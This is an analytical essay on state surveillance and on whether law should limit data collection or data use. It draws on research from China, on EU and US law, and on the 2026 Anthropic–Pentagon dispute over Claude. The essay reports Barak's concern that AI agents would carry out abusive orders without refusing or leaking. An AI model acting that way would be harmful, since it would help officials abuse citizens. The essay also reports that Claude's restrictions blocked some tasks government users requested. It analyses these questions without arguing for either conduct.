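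The wider claim, that only actual uses count, is harder to act on. Sweden, like the Netherlands, kept detailed population registers, but Germany never occupied Sweden. Suppose that in 1935 a clerk in Stockholm and another in Amsterdam each filled in a card for a Jewish resident. If only actual uses count, what the Amsterdam clerk did was far more harmful, although neither clerk could have known it. That may be the right account of harm, but it would not have helped either clerk decide what to write on the card, because they had to decide before anyone knew who would read it. They would have needed to consider what might happen to the register, how likely it was and how bad it would be. Once the view that harm depends on use includes possible future uses, it becomes a view about risk, and collecting the information creates that risk.

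Königs accepts that real states might later misuse the information they collect. He finds collection unobjectionable in his hypothetical benign state partly because its checks and balances, which he calls "unrealistically robust", remove any danger of later misuse. A critic who thinks collection is bad in itself will still disagree with him about the benign state, but they will have much less to disagree about in a country that holds elections now and might one day stop.

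On either view, the policy claim that law should limit use rather than collection looks weak. The officials who set up an archive decide what goes into it and how long it stays there, but they can't control what their successors do with it. A later government can repeal a limit on use and apply the new rule to everything already on file, whereas repealing a limit on collection wouldn't give it records that were never made.

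This argument supports counting the risk, which the benefits will sometimes outweigh. In the illustrative city, keeping everything adds about £59 million of expected harm over 30 years, or roughly £2 per resident per year. If the older records helped solve enough murders to outweigh that harm, the city should keep them. But only the benefits of records more than a year old belong in this comparison, and supporters of an archive often cite the benefits of the whole system. In Togo, for example, old phone records were much less useful than recent ones for identifying poor people.

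Some institutions can't avoid the risk by collecting less. The IRS needs to know where people live, and a hospital needs to know what is wrong with its patients. If immigrants respond by not filing tax returns or not taking their children to a doctor, they protect themselves from deportation but suffer other serious harms. They have to rely on limits on how their information is used, even though a hostile government would remove those limits first.

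## How better surveillance changes what governments choose to do

Records can become dangerous when a new government inherits them. Better surveillance can also change what a government does under the same leaders and with the same aims, because it makes some policies work that used to fail. Research on authoritarian states suggests that having a surveillance system changes which decision looks best to officials. The causal claim, that technology doesn't determine how people use the data, doesn't account for this because it assumes that officials acquire a system and then decide freely what to do with it.

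### Clinics for everyone or prison for a few

Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) starts from the problem that people who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a dictator can't easily tell who is content and who is only being careful. Mao Zedong tried to find out by inviting criticism in the 1950s with the line "Let a hundred flowers bloom", and letters flooded into government offices, as the science magazine Nautilus recounts. By July 1957 he had ended the campaign, and the authorities sent hundreds of thousands of critics to labour camps or executed them, which would have discouraged most people from speaking openly again.

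Xu divides a regime's opponents into radicals and moderates. Radicals are few, but they are readier to protest and to organise others. Moderates are numerous and join in only when somebody else leads, so a large protest needs both. The argument then has four steps:

1. A ruler who can't tell the two groups apart can't arrest only the radicals. Arresting people indiscriminately damages the economy, provokes a backlash and may divide the elite.
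2. Buying off the radicals one by one doesn't work either. Their price is high, and neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain once the danger has passed.
3. The ruler therefore pays for things that everyone can use, such as clinics and schools. The radicals stay angry, but the moderates are content enough to stay at home.
4. Surveillance then reveals who the radicals are. Arresting them costs less than keeping everyone else content, so the ruler arrests more people and spends less on clinics.

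A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the switch happens. Suppose a county chief can prevent a protest for certain by spending *G* on public services. Arrests cost only *R*, but they prevent the protest only if the police identify the radicals, which they do with probability *q*. A protest would cost the chief *L*. Arrests are the cheaper policy when

$$R + (1-q)L < G$$

Let *G* be 10 million yuan, *R* 2 million and *L* 40 million. If the police have a 50% chance of finding the radicals, arrests have an expected cost of 22 million, so the chief builds clinics. If new software raises the chance to 90%, the expected cost falls to 6 million, and the chief makes arrests instead, without being any crueller or changing the goal of a quiet county. Arrests cost less than clinics when the chance is above 80%.

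The moderates' loss poses a problem for the use view. A woman who has never complained about anything loses a clinic because the police can now identify somebody else. An inspector who examined every search of her records would find nothing wrong, and she would have lost the clinic even if she had left no records. The spending cut could still be called a use of the whole archive, since it rests on what the archive reveals.

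Step 2 is the weakest. Chinese officials sometimes direct benefits to people they distrust, as Pan found with dibao. Xu accepts that surveillance may also have helped officials target benefits at individuals, and can't rule out that this affected welfare spending.

### The Golden Shield

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's central government approved in 2001. The first phase, which ended in 2005, connected databases of residents to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and to software that searched online forums for keywords. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras to some counties in three waves, which took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

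The study covers about 2,860 counties, which average around 500,000 residents and handle both local policing and local welfare. Because some counties got the system before others, Xu could compare how much each group changed over the same years. This comparison controls for lasting differences between counties, such as location. The spending records run from 1994 to 2007, and a database of 4,531 political detentions runs from 2006 to 2017.

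| Outcome | Phase tested | Difference in counties with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Public security spending | Databases | 3.6–11.6% higher |
| Welfare spending | Databases | About 31 million yuan lower |
| Agriculture spending | Databases | About 10 million yuan lower |
| Education spending | Databases | No clear difference |
| Political prisoners | Cameras | 0.08–0.10 more per county per year |
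| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain output | Cameras | 4.7% lower |
| Welfare centres and school pupils | Cameras | No clear difference |

The ranges come from two statistical methods, one of which probably underestimates the effect while the other overestimates it, so Xu treats their estimates as lower and upper bounds. The increase in political prisoners is only about one per county every ten years, but that is large relative to the average of 0.13 per county per year, and in Xu's theory a ruler needs to arrest only a few organisers. Welfare spending still grew in counties with the system, but more slowly than elsewhere. The difference is about 60 yuan a year per resident in an average county.

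Other explanations fit the figures less well. If officials had mainly used the system to learn what people needed, welfare spending should have risen faster where they had it. If the police had simply taken money from other budgets, the shortfall in those budgets should have roughly matched the gain in security spending. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than that gain, or about 40% larger without education, where the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

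The evidence has several weak points. The spending records cover only two years after the first phase. Xu identified the early finishers from awards that the Ministry of Public Security gave about 40 prefectures for completing the first phase well. Police forces that impressed the ministry may have been about to grow anyway, though this is less likely because spending had followed similar paths in both groups until then. Security budgets also pay for courts and ordinary policing. The prisoner database depends on what human rights groups could find out, and grain output is only an indirect measure of what a county spends on farming.

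By 2017 the difference in prisoner numbers had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Chen and Zhan found that public compliance with new surveillance in China also faded, so both arrests and compliance may fall from their initial levels.

Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that can't fund themselves with oil or similar revenue. Nearly all the data predate modern AI. Face recognition became part of the system late in the period, and nobody was yet using language models to read a county's messages.

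### Face recognition after unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied what Chinese police bought after unrest. They combined reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with police contracts for face recognition. One contract, signed by a city police department in Heilongjiang in 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

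Police bought more face recognition technology in the three months after local unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest that weather could explain. Thunderstorms affect whether people gather but give the police no other obvious reason to buy face recognition. The estimated effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

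The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Where police had one standard deviation more face recognition, weather that usually leads to unrest produced about a quarter less of it. Where they also had more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. The statistical evidence for the first result is borderline in the simplest version of Beraja and colleagues' analysis and stronger once they account for population.

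Cameras without face recognition did not suppress unrest, so collecting more footage was not enough without software to identify the people in it. Face recognition that banks, schools and hospitals had bought did not suppress unrest either. The effect depended on who had the technology, which supports the weak causal claim that one technology can serve several ends. But the police bought the software when they had protesters to find, so their choice among those ends was not random.

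Governments' purchases for political control then affected what other buyers could get. Within two years of winning a police contract after local unrest, a company had released about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Tools for both sides

Phones help police find dissidents and also help dissidents find each other. Early writers on the internet expected dissidents to benefit more. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) built a mathematical model in which technology makes both organising and repression easier. They focus on preventive repression, which is anything a government does to stop opponents before they can mobilise, such as monitoring and censorship.

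In simplified form, suppose the government puts effort *r* into prevention, which succeeds with probability *S(r)*. The opposition puts effort *p* into organising and, if nobody stops it first, brings the government down with probability *π(p)*. The government then falls with probability

$$[1-S(r)]\,\pi(p)$$

The government gains more from prevention when the opposition works harder, because the threat is larger. But more prevention reduces what the opposition gains from organising, since the police will probably break up the group before its work matters. If a new messaging app makes organising easier, the opposition would like to do more, but the government expects this and steps up its monitoring, which discourages the opposition. Technology that makes monitoring easier also leads to more monitoring and discourages the opposition. In Dragu and Lupu's model, technological progress always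 raises the level of preventive repression and makes it more likely to succeed, even though the technology helps both sides.

Better surveillance can improve human rights statistics while freedom declines, because a government that stops protests from forming doesn't need to suppress them violently. Dragu and Lupu ask how people should judge a case where "no protester is shot because there are no protests". Anyone who measured the harm of surveillance by counting violent uses would count this case as an improvement.

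Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* (2026) models a government that doesn't know how bad conditions are and must decide whether to repress. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which frightens them. But surveillance also lets them reach officials with their complaints. If everyone in a town can see that the water is filthy, and everyone knows that officials read their posts, they may all complain in order to get the problem fixed. Officials learn less from coordinated complaints than from independent ones, and in the model this lowers expected repression. Surveillance can therefore increase dissent if people have public information to coordinate around.

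There is some historical evidence that surveillance can provoke protest. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski 2022) used formerly secret files from Communist Poland and found that communities exposed to secret police officers protested more, though they engaged in less sabotage. Widespread anger at the surveillance seems to have been part of the reason. Surveillance by software may provoke less anger, as it did among the Chinese students Xu (2023) surveyed, so the Polish result may not apply well to a system that people hardly notice.

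How bold people are also matters. Nautilus reports that in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, a more defiant population keeps dissenting for longer as surveillance grows. In all of these models, the outcome depends on more than the ruler's intentions. Better surveillance changes what citizens expect, and the ruler then has to respond to what they do.

### Staff who refuse

Rulers who want to misuse information have usually needed many people to help. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of President Nixon's opponents to investigate. Walters locked it in a safe and did nothing. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak worries that AI could remove this obstacle. He points out that authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy, and that the KGB went through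 repeated purges to keep its staff loyal. AI agents could do much of the same work for whoever controls their training or instructions, without leaking documents or refusing an illegal order.

A little arithmetic shows why the number of people matters. If an unlawful programme needs *n* people, and each independently has a chance *f* of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that none of them does is

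$$(1-f)^n$$

If each person involved has a 1% chance of refusing or leaking, a programme that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of avoiding both, compared with 90% for a programme that needs ten. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but employees who see their colleagues obey are more likely to obey too. It therefore probably overstates the chance that someone will refuse or leak. Dutch civil servants marked the files of Jewish residents, and East Germany found all the informers it needed.

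Human refusal is therefore a weak check, but losing it matters more for some orders than for others. Automating lawful and popular orders saves only wages, because staff would carry them out anyway, while automating orders that many staff would have resisted also removes that resistance. So even if AI makes every task cheaper by the same amount, the tasks that decent people would have refused become feasible to a greater degree than the rest.

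Barak doubts that training AI systems to refuse too would be enough. In his example, AI agents replace the staff of the tax agency, and its leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each agent gets one taxpayer's file and a legitimate-looking instruction, so even an agent with good values may have no way to know why somebody picked that taxpayer. A human auditor who reads the news may notice that all the recent cases concern critics of the president, but an agent that starts fresh with each task can't see the pattern. Developers could give agents memory, or have another system look for patterns across all the audits, and Barak thinks AI can expand oversight as much as surveillance. But the agency's leaders would have to want that oversight, or somebody outside the agency would have to impose it.

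Chinese police forces have begun to use software in place of some staff. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Xu adds that dictators may welcome such a change because a large security service can overthrow the ruler it serves. Officers still have to make the arrests, but an officer who receives a name and an address may know even less about the reasons than Barak's tax agent.

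### What changes in a democracy

Xu's argument doesn't easily apply to countries with free elections. Moderates there can vote, so a government that closes their clinic may lose office, and courts can release people whom the police arrest for their opinions. Elected leaders also know more about what voters want, because voters tell them. In 2015, the US Congress responded to Snowden's revelations about the NSA's programmes by limiting the bulk collection of phone records.

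*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more of it from China in years of domestic unrest, but did not buy more of other advanced technology in those years. Their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time, though this doesn't show that the purchases caused it. Mature democracies showed neither the increase in purchases from China during unrest nor the institutional decline, although they made more purchases on average (about 18 each, against 8.5 for the other group).

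*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a 2025 article by Carter and Carter, comes closer to measuring what governments did with their purchases. Carter and Carter examined 153 projects by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries, worth about $1.6 billion. They used similar countries to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country without the equipment. In autocracies, internet censorship, shutdowns and social media monitoring rose afterwards by roughly 20–25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. In democracies, they found no clear or consistent effect.

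The lack of a clear effect in democracies is less reassuring for monitoring than for arrests. The estimated increase in social media monitoring was between half and three quarters as large in democracies as in autocracies, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimates for arrests and shutdowns were small decreases. So the equipment may have helped some elected governments watch people more, even if it didn't lead them to punish more. All these measures rest on experts' judgements of each country, and secret monitoring is hard for experts to detect.

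Democracies with active civil societies, working courts and free media seem better protected against abuses of surveillance. In Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei equipment, the president quietly set up a unit in 2018 that compiled confidential personal data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, several senior officials resigned, and the president closed the unit. In Zambia, which also elected its leaders, security forces used Huawei technology to intercept journalists' encrypted messages, follow their movements and arrest them. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* adds that democracies whose leaders have weakened their institutions, such as India under Narendra Modi, seem more likely to shut down the internet or monitor the media.

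Elections don't remove the incentive to punish opponents. Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, had come to power in a free election. When he faced a recall campaign in 2004, he obtained the names of several million voters who had signed the petition to remove him, and his government distributed them through the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu reports that the earnings of the people on the list fell by about 5% and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Chávez could punish these voters because the petition, unlike a secret ballot, revealed who they were.

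No study like Xu's seems to exist for a mature democracy, so nobody knows whether better surveillance reduces spending on public services there. If it does, the effect may appear first among residents who can't vote. Xu's theory concerns people a ruler must keep quiet but doesn't need to please, and in a democracy that description fits immigrants without legal status better than it fits citizens.

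### Are technologies neutral?

The political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, makes the best-known argument that technologies are not politically neutral. One of its two claims is that a design can settle a political question. One example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep buses, and so poor and Black New Yorkers, away from the beach. Historians have since questioned the story, partly because the parkways already excluded buses. Another of Winner's examples does not depend on anyone intending the result. Researchers in California developed a tomato harvester that only large farms could afford, and the number of growers fell from about 4,000 to 600 in roughly a decade.

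Winner's other claim is that some technologies require particular forms of authority, or at least fit them well. A country with an atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command to control it. A central archive of everyone's movements is a weaker example, because a legislature can divide authority over it among judges, auditors and police. But someone still has to decide who may search it, and a society without the archive doesn't have to give anyone that power.

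The opposing view is that a tool is politically neutral until somebody uses it. Dragu and Lupu open their article with Aldous Huxley's 1958 statement of this view, that mass communication is "neither good nor bad" and can serve democrats or dictators. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, had called AI a surveillance technology. Daniel Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, defends a version of the neutral view against her in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*. He replies that people use binoculars to watch birds and football matches as well as each other, and that AI can detect tumours and help farmers raise their yields. He would reserve the label for technologies whose primary purpose is surveillance, such as wiretaps.

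Castro is right that AI as a whole is far too varied for Whittaker's label. But he concedes in his own test that some technologies are made for particular uses, and a police face recognition network is much closer to a wiretap than to a tumour detector. A tool's primary purpose is also a poor guide to its effects, as with the tomato harvester and Togo's call logs.

Müller's middle position, that technologies make some uses easier and so more frequent, fits the research best. Surveillance makes dissidents easier to find, which explains why Xu's county chief turns from clinics to arrests even though the chief's motives haven't changed. It also explains why the same equipment had different effects in different countries, since easier detection matters little to a government that doesn't want to find dissidents or can't get away with it. No technology in these studies forced a use on anyone,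 which is consistent with the weak causal claim. But the studies contradict the strong claim that surveillance makes no use more likely than another, at least for authoritarian governments.

How hard it is for governments to surveil people also depends on how technology is designed. Google's decision to move location histories onto people's phones made it harder for police to get that data, even though the law hadn't changed.

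## Whether use can be restricted once the information exists

When Google moved location histories onto people's phones, it gave up its own copy. Most organisations instead keep their records and accept rules on how they may use them. If the harm of surveillance depends on use, good rules should be enough to prevent it, but they have to bind employees, later owners and governments, all of whom may be able to reach records that already exist.

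### The case for regulating use

In 2014, the year after Snowden's disclosures, President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST) recommended in *Big Data and Privacy* that policy focus more on how data is used and less on its collection and analysis. The advisers argued that nobody can reliably recognise sensitive data when a device records it. A camera picks up more than its owner needs, and later analysis may find private facts in the pictures. A rule restricting collection would therefore miss a lot of sensitive data or block a lot of useful data. They also thought that deletion and anonymisation were too unreliable, and that people could no longer give meaningful consent to so much recording.

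PCAST distinguished between people who collect data, people who analyse it and people who use the results, and attributed the harm to the users. It doubted that lawmakers could regulate "mere inference" about a person, but suggested that they might regulate the "moment of particularization", when analysis first yields data about an individual. In the example of police searching a city's messages for likely protesters, that moment would come when the model writes its assessment of the woman who needs a babysitter.

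Craig Mundie, a Microsoft adviser who sat on the council's working group, made a similar case in a magazine article that spring. He proposed putting each piece of personal data in a digital wrapper that specifies its permitted uses. A program would need approval to open the wrapper, auditors could follow what it did, and misuse would be a serious crime. Mundie compared this to the software meant to stop people from copying films they buy online. People still copy films despite that software, so wrappers might be bypassed too. A wrapper also can't control what an official remembers after reading the file.

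In Brookings' *Databuse*, the legal writer Benjamin Wittes argued that people accept some tracking but object when someone uses the data against them. Shoppers let a supermarket track their purchases for a small discount, and they are glad when a bank's computers scan their spending for fraud. Wittes concluded that much of what people call privacy is a wish for protection against "databuse", the unjustified handling of their data against their interests and without their knowing consent.

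People's behaviour is weak evidence for Wittes's view that society has judged convenience to matter more than seclusion. A shopper can see the discount but can't know what an insurer might do with her purchase records in ten years, and someone who carries a phone because her employer insists on it hasn't chosen convenience over seclusion. Wittes himself grants that nobody can easily live a modern life without leaving such records. His definition of databuse also includes unjustified collection, so even his proposal limits more than use.

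### Why critics wanted limits on both

The legal scholars Bedoya and Vladeck (2014) argued that mass collection isn't inevitable. Taking photographs doesn't by itself lead to face recognition, for example, because a company must first turn each face into a "faceprint" and store it. Facebook did this to hundreds of millions of users without asking, and regulators in Ireland and Hamburg made it delete the faceprints of its European users. Google offered a similar feature only to people who chose it.

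Bedoya and Vladeck also use PCAST's main argument against it, reasoning that if nobody can foresee what a set of data will reveal, nobody can list its harmful uses in advance. PCAST could answer that a rule can forbid an outcome regardless of how someone reaches it. Bedoya and Vladeck partly accept this, since they think a ban on medical profiling could have stopped Target from predicting which customers were pregnant, even though Target would still have recorded their purchases.

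A ban on harmful uses requires people to agree that the outcome is wrong, and they often agree too late. After the Second World War, the American military tapped phones and monitored mail to find gay servicemembers and discharge them. In 1987 the government began testing green card applicants for HIV and refusing permanent residence to those who had it, a policy that lasted until 2010. Few legislators at the time would have put either practice on a list of harmful uses. Bedoya and Vladeck still call use limits an "essential backstop", and they also want people to have control over collection.

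In *Why Collection Matters*, Brookman and Hans list five threats that arise once a company has collected personal data. They argue that the company's internal rules can fully deal with only one of them.

| Threat | Why rules on use may not prevent it |
|---|---|
| Data breach | Hackers don't follow the company's rules |
| Misuse by employees | A determined employee may break them |
| Unwanted new uses by the company | They can prevent this, for as long as the company keeps them |
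| Government access | A court or agency can compel the company to hand over data |
| Chilling effects | Customers can't see whether the company follows its rules |

Even a company that limits how it uses data may not keep doing so. The online toy shop Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' details, but tried to sell them when the business failed in 2000. Brookman and Hans don't claim that the interest in limiting collection always outweighs a company's interest in the data. They think deletion is probably the best remedy after collection, though customers can't easily check whether a company has deleted their data either.

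Schneier's *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions* (2014) describes the push for use limits as business lobbying. He guessed that companies expected to loosen the rules on use gradually once they had the data, and that they would find rules on collection harder to loosen. This is speculation about motives, and PCAST's arguments deserve an answer whoever benefits from them. But the imbalance he describes doesn't depend on motives, because loosening a rule on use lets a company do more with the records it already holds, just as it would for a later government.

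Misuse is also hard to detect. A regulator can see a camera on a lamp post or test what an app transmits, but a search inside a company's database leaves no outward sign. Suppose an insurer gains *g* by secretly using pharmacy records to set its prices, regulators have a chance *d* of finding out, and the fine is *F*. The fine deters an insurer that cares only about money if

$$dF > g$$

If misuse would gain a company €5 million and the chance of discovery is 2%, the fine must exceed €250 million to deter it. European data protection law caps fines at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an insurer with a turnover of €2 billion, the cap is €80 million, so the misuse would still be profitable on average. Regulators could lower the necessary fine by inspecting more often, or legislators could make executives face prison for misuse, as Mundie in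 effect proposed. Neither fines nor prison terms work well against a government agency whose leaders have ordered the misuse.

### What European law limits

The European Union limits both the collection of personal data and their later use. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an organisation must have a specific purpose when it collects personal data. It must collect only the data it needs for that purpose and delete them when it no longer needs them for that purpose. It also must not later process the data in a way incompatible with the purpose, a rule lawyers call purpose limitation.

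To decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, an organisation considers how closely the two are related, what the people concerned would expect, how the new use could affect them and how sensitive the data are. A gym that logs visits to bill its members could probably use the log to decide whether it needs more showers, but it could hardly sell the log to a life insurer. These rules apply even if the gym only analyses the log, because the GDPR defines "processing" to include collecting, storing, consulting and combining data as well as acting on them.

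Purpose limitation is weakest against the state. National laws can allow authorities to reuse data for policing or public security, police have separate rules, and national security falls outside the GDPR. Changing a definition can also weaken the rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that the GDPR would no longer cover some records for a company that can't itself identify the people in them. Such a change would apply to existing records as well as new ones.

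The EU's AI Act comes closer to a list of forbidden uses, and its bans have applied since February 2025. They cover, among other things:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- inferring someone's politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as their face
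- live face recognition by police in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

One ban on the list limits collection. It forbids building a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras.

A list of bans can leave gaps. Probably none of these bans covers the query that ranks likely protesters, because the software infers people's plans from their messages rather than their faces, and attending a protest is no crime. Other European laws might stop the police from getting the messages or using them this way. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

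### Searching and buying data in the United States

American intelligence law provides a better test of whether use limits work, because officials have counted some of the violations. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA compels American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. It needs no individual warrants, even though it also collects messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. The FBI can search part of the collection for an American's name or email address. The main protection for Americans is therefore a limit on searching data that the government already holds.

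A court opinion released in 2023 found that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times over several years. Agents had searched for people arrested at racial justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. By then the FBI had changed its system so that agents had to choose to include this data in a search, explain in writing why they wanted it and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to about 57,000 in 2023.

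This is evidence that limits on use can change behaviour. But the limits failed on a large scale first, and they needed logs, auditors from outside the FBI and a court that could demand corrections. Congress can also easily reopen them. In April 2024, an amendment that would have required a warrant for most of these searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212-212 tie. Congress instead put some of the FBI's new procedures into law and renewed the programme for two years, so the argument over warrants returned in 2026.

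Data that agencies buy have weaker protection. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data and didn't think *Carpenter* required a warrant. It kept the locations of American phones in a separate database, which staff needed special permission to search. The agency said it had granted that permission five times in two and a half years. If that count was accurate, the agency rarely allowed searches, but it had written the rule itself and could change it.

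The House passed a bill in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to impose a similar limit on its police. EFF complained in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress had still not adopted adequate safeguards and had left Americans relying on private companies to decide when to help with mass surveillance.

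### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon used its AI model Claude. The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces. Anthropic later loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on the mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeals court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

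In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

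The government argued mainly about who should decide how the technology is used. The Pentagon's spokesman said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it. But Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* also quotes the administration's view that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

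This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier with different values might refuse uses that most people want. EFF sided with Anthropic in court, but it too disliked letting a few powerful people decide in closed contract negotiations how much surveillance the public faces. It wanted Congress to decide, while Thayer wanted the department to have the final say within existing law.

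OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. Within days, after critics pointed to gaps, OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibited intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, expressly including tracking people with data bought from companies. OpenAI also said it would keep running its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. It said a later change in surveillance law would not loosen the terms, because the contract referred to the law as it then stood.

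This agreement was closer to Anthropic's position than the phrase "all lawful purposes" suggests. Much still depends on the meaning of "intentionally". Officials don't describe the NSA's acquisition of Americans' messages under Section 702 as intentional surveillance of Americans, so a model that summarised those messages might comply with the contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the labels in separate courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of the labels. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).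 EFF notes that she left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic said it had no remote switch that could turn Claude off. The court answered that Anthropic's training shapes what each new version will do, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. Stanciuc reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested.

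Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a supply chain risk too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as continuing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Judge Lin's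 decision and the appeals court's decision both stand because they concern different laws.

Whatever the courts decide, the dispute shows that a contract can be a weak limit on use. The Pentagon was powerful enough to punish Anthropic's refusal and could turn to another supplier. Anthropic would also have had trouble checking that the Pentagon kept to the terms. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that it has no way to control its models once the military deploys them in classified settings. The argument supported Anthropic's denial that it could sabotage an operation, but if it is right, the company might also never learn of a breach.

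Training a model to refuse is a different kind of limit because the refusals apply wherever the model is used. But on the appeals court's reading, the same training helped make Claude a supply chain risk. Barak's example of the tax audits also suggested that a model given one innocent-looking file at a time may fail to identify what it should refuse.

### What "lawful" leaves open

The Pentagon said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, while Anthropic said that the government could lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' lives. Both can be right if they mean different things by surveillance. Under American law, the word often refers to intercepting communications or obtaining records that require a warrant. Most people would also use it for an agency buying records of a million people's movements and having a model describe each person.

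Suppose a woman installs a weather app and agrees to terms that allow it to sell her location. A broker buys the data and resells it to a federal agency, which uses a model to infer that she sleeps at one address, works at another, visited a cancer clinic four times in May and attended two protests. The broker may have broken no law, and the agency needed no warrant to buy the data. If no other rule forbids the analysis, it is lawful, and a contract that permits all lawful uses would allow the same analysis of everyone in the database.

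Other rules might forbid the analysis. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their right to free speech, but it has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement activity. Intelligence agencies also have internal guidelines on Americans' data. Whether an analysis is lawful may then depend on how a government lawyer interprets those exceptions. Outsiders rarely see these interpretations, and courts rarely review them. Two civil liberties groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic that described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

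Legislators also wrote many of the existing rules when no agency had the staff to read a million location histories, so they had little reason to forbid it. The lack of a ban is therefore weak evidence that anyone approved of the practice. A term that allows all lawful uses permits uses that legislators haven't yet considered.

### Logs and their readers

Technical limits are meant to make some misuse impossible, or at least visible. An access log records who opened a file, when and for what stated reason. PCAST hoped that each piece of data would carry a record of its origin, its permitted uses and everyone who had opened it, so that software could check continuously for violations.

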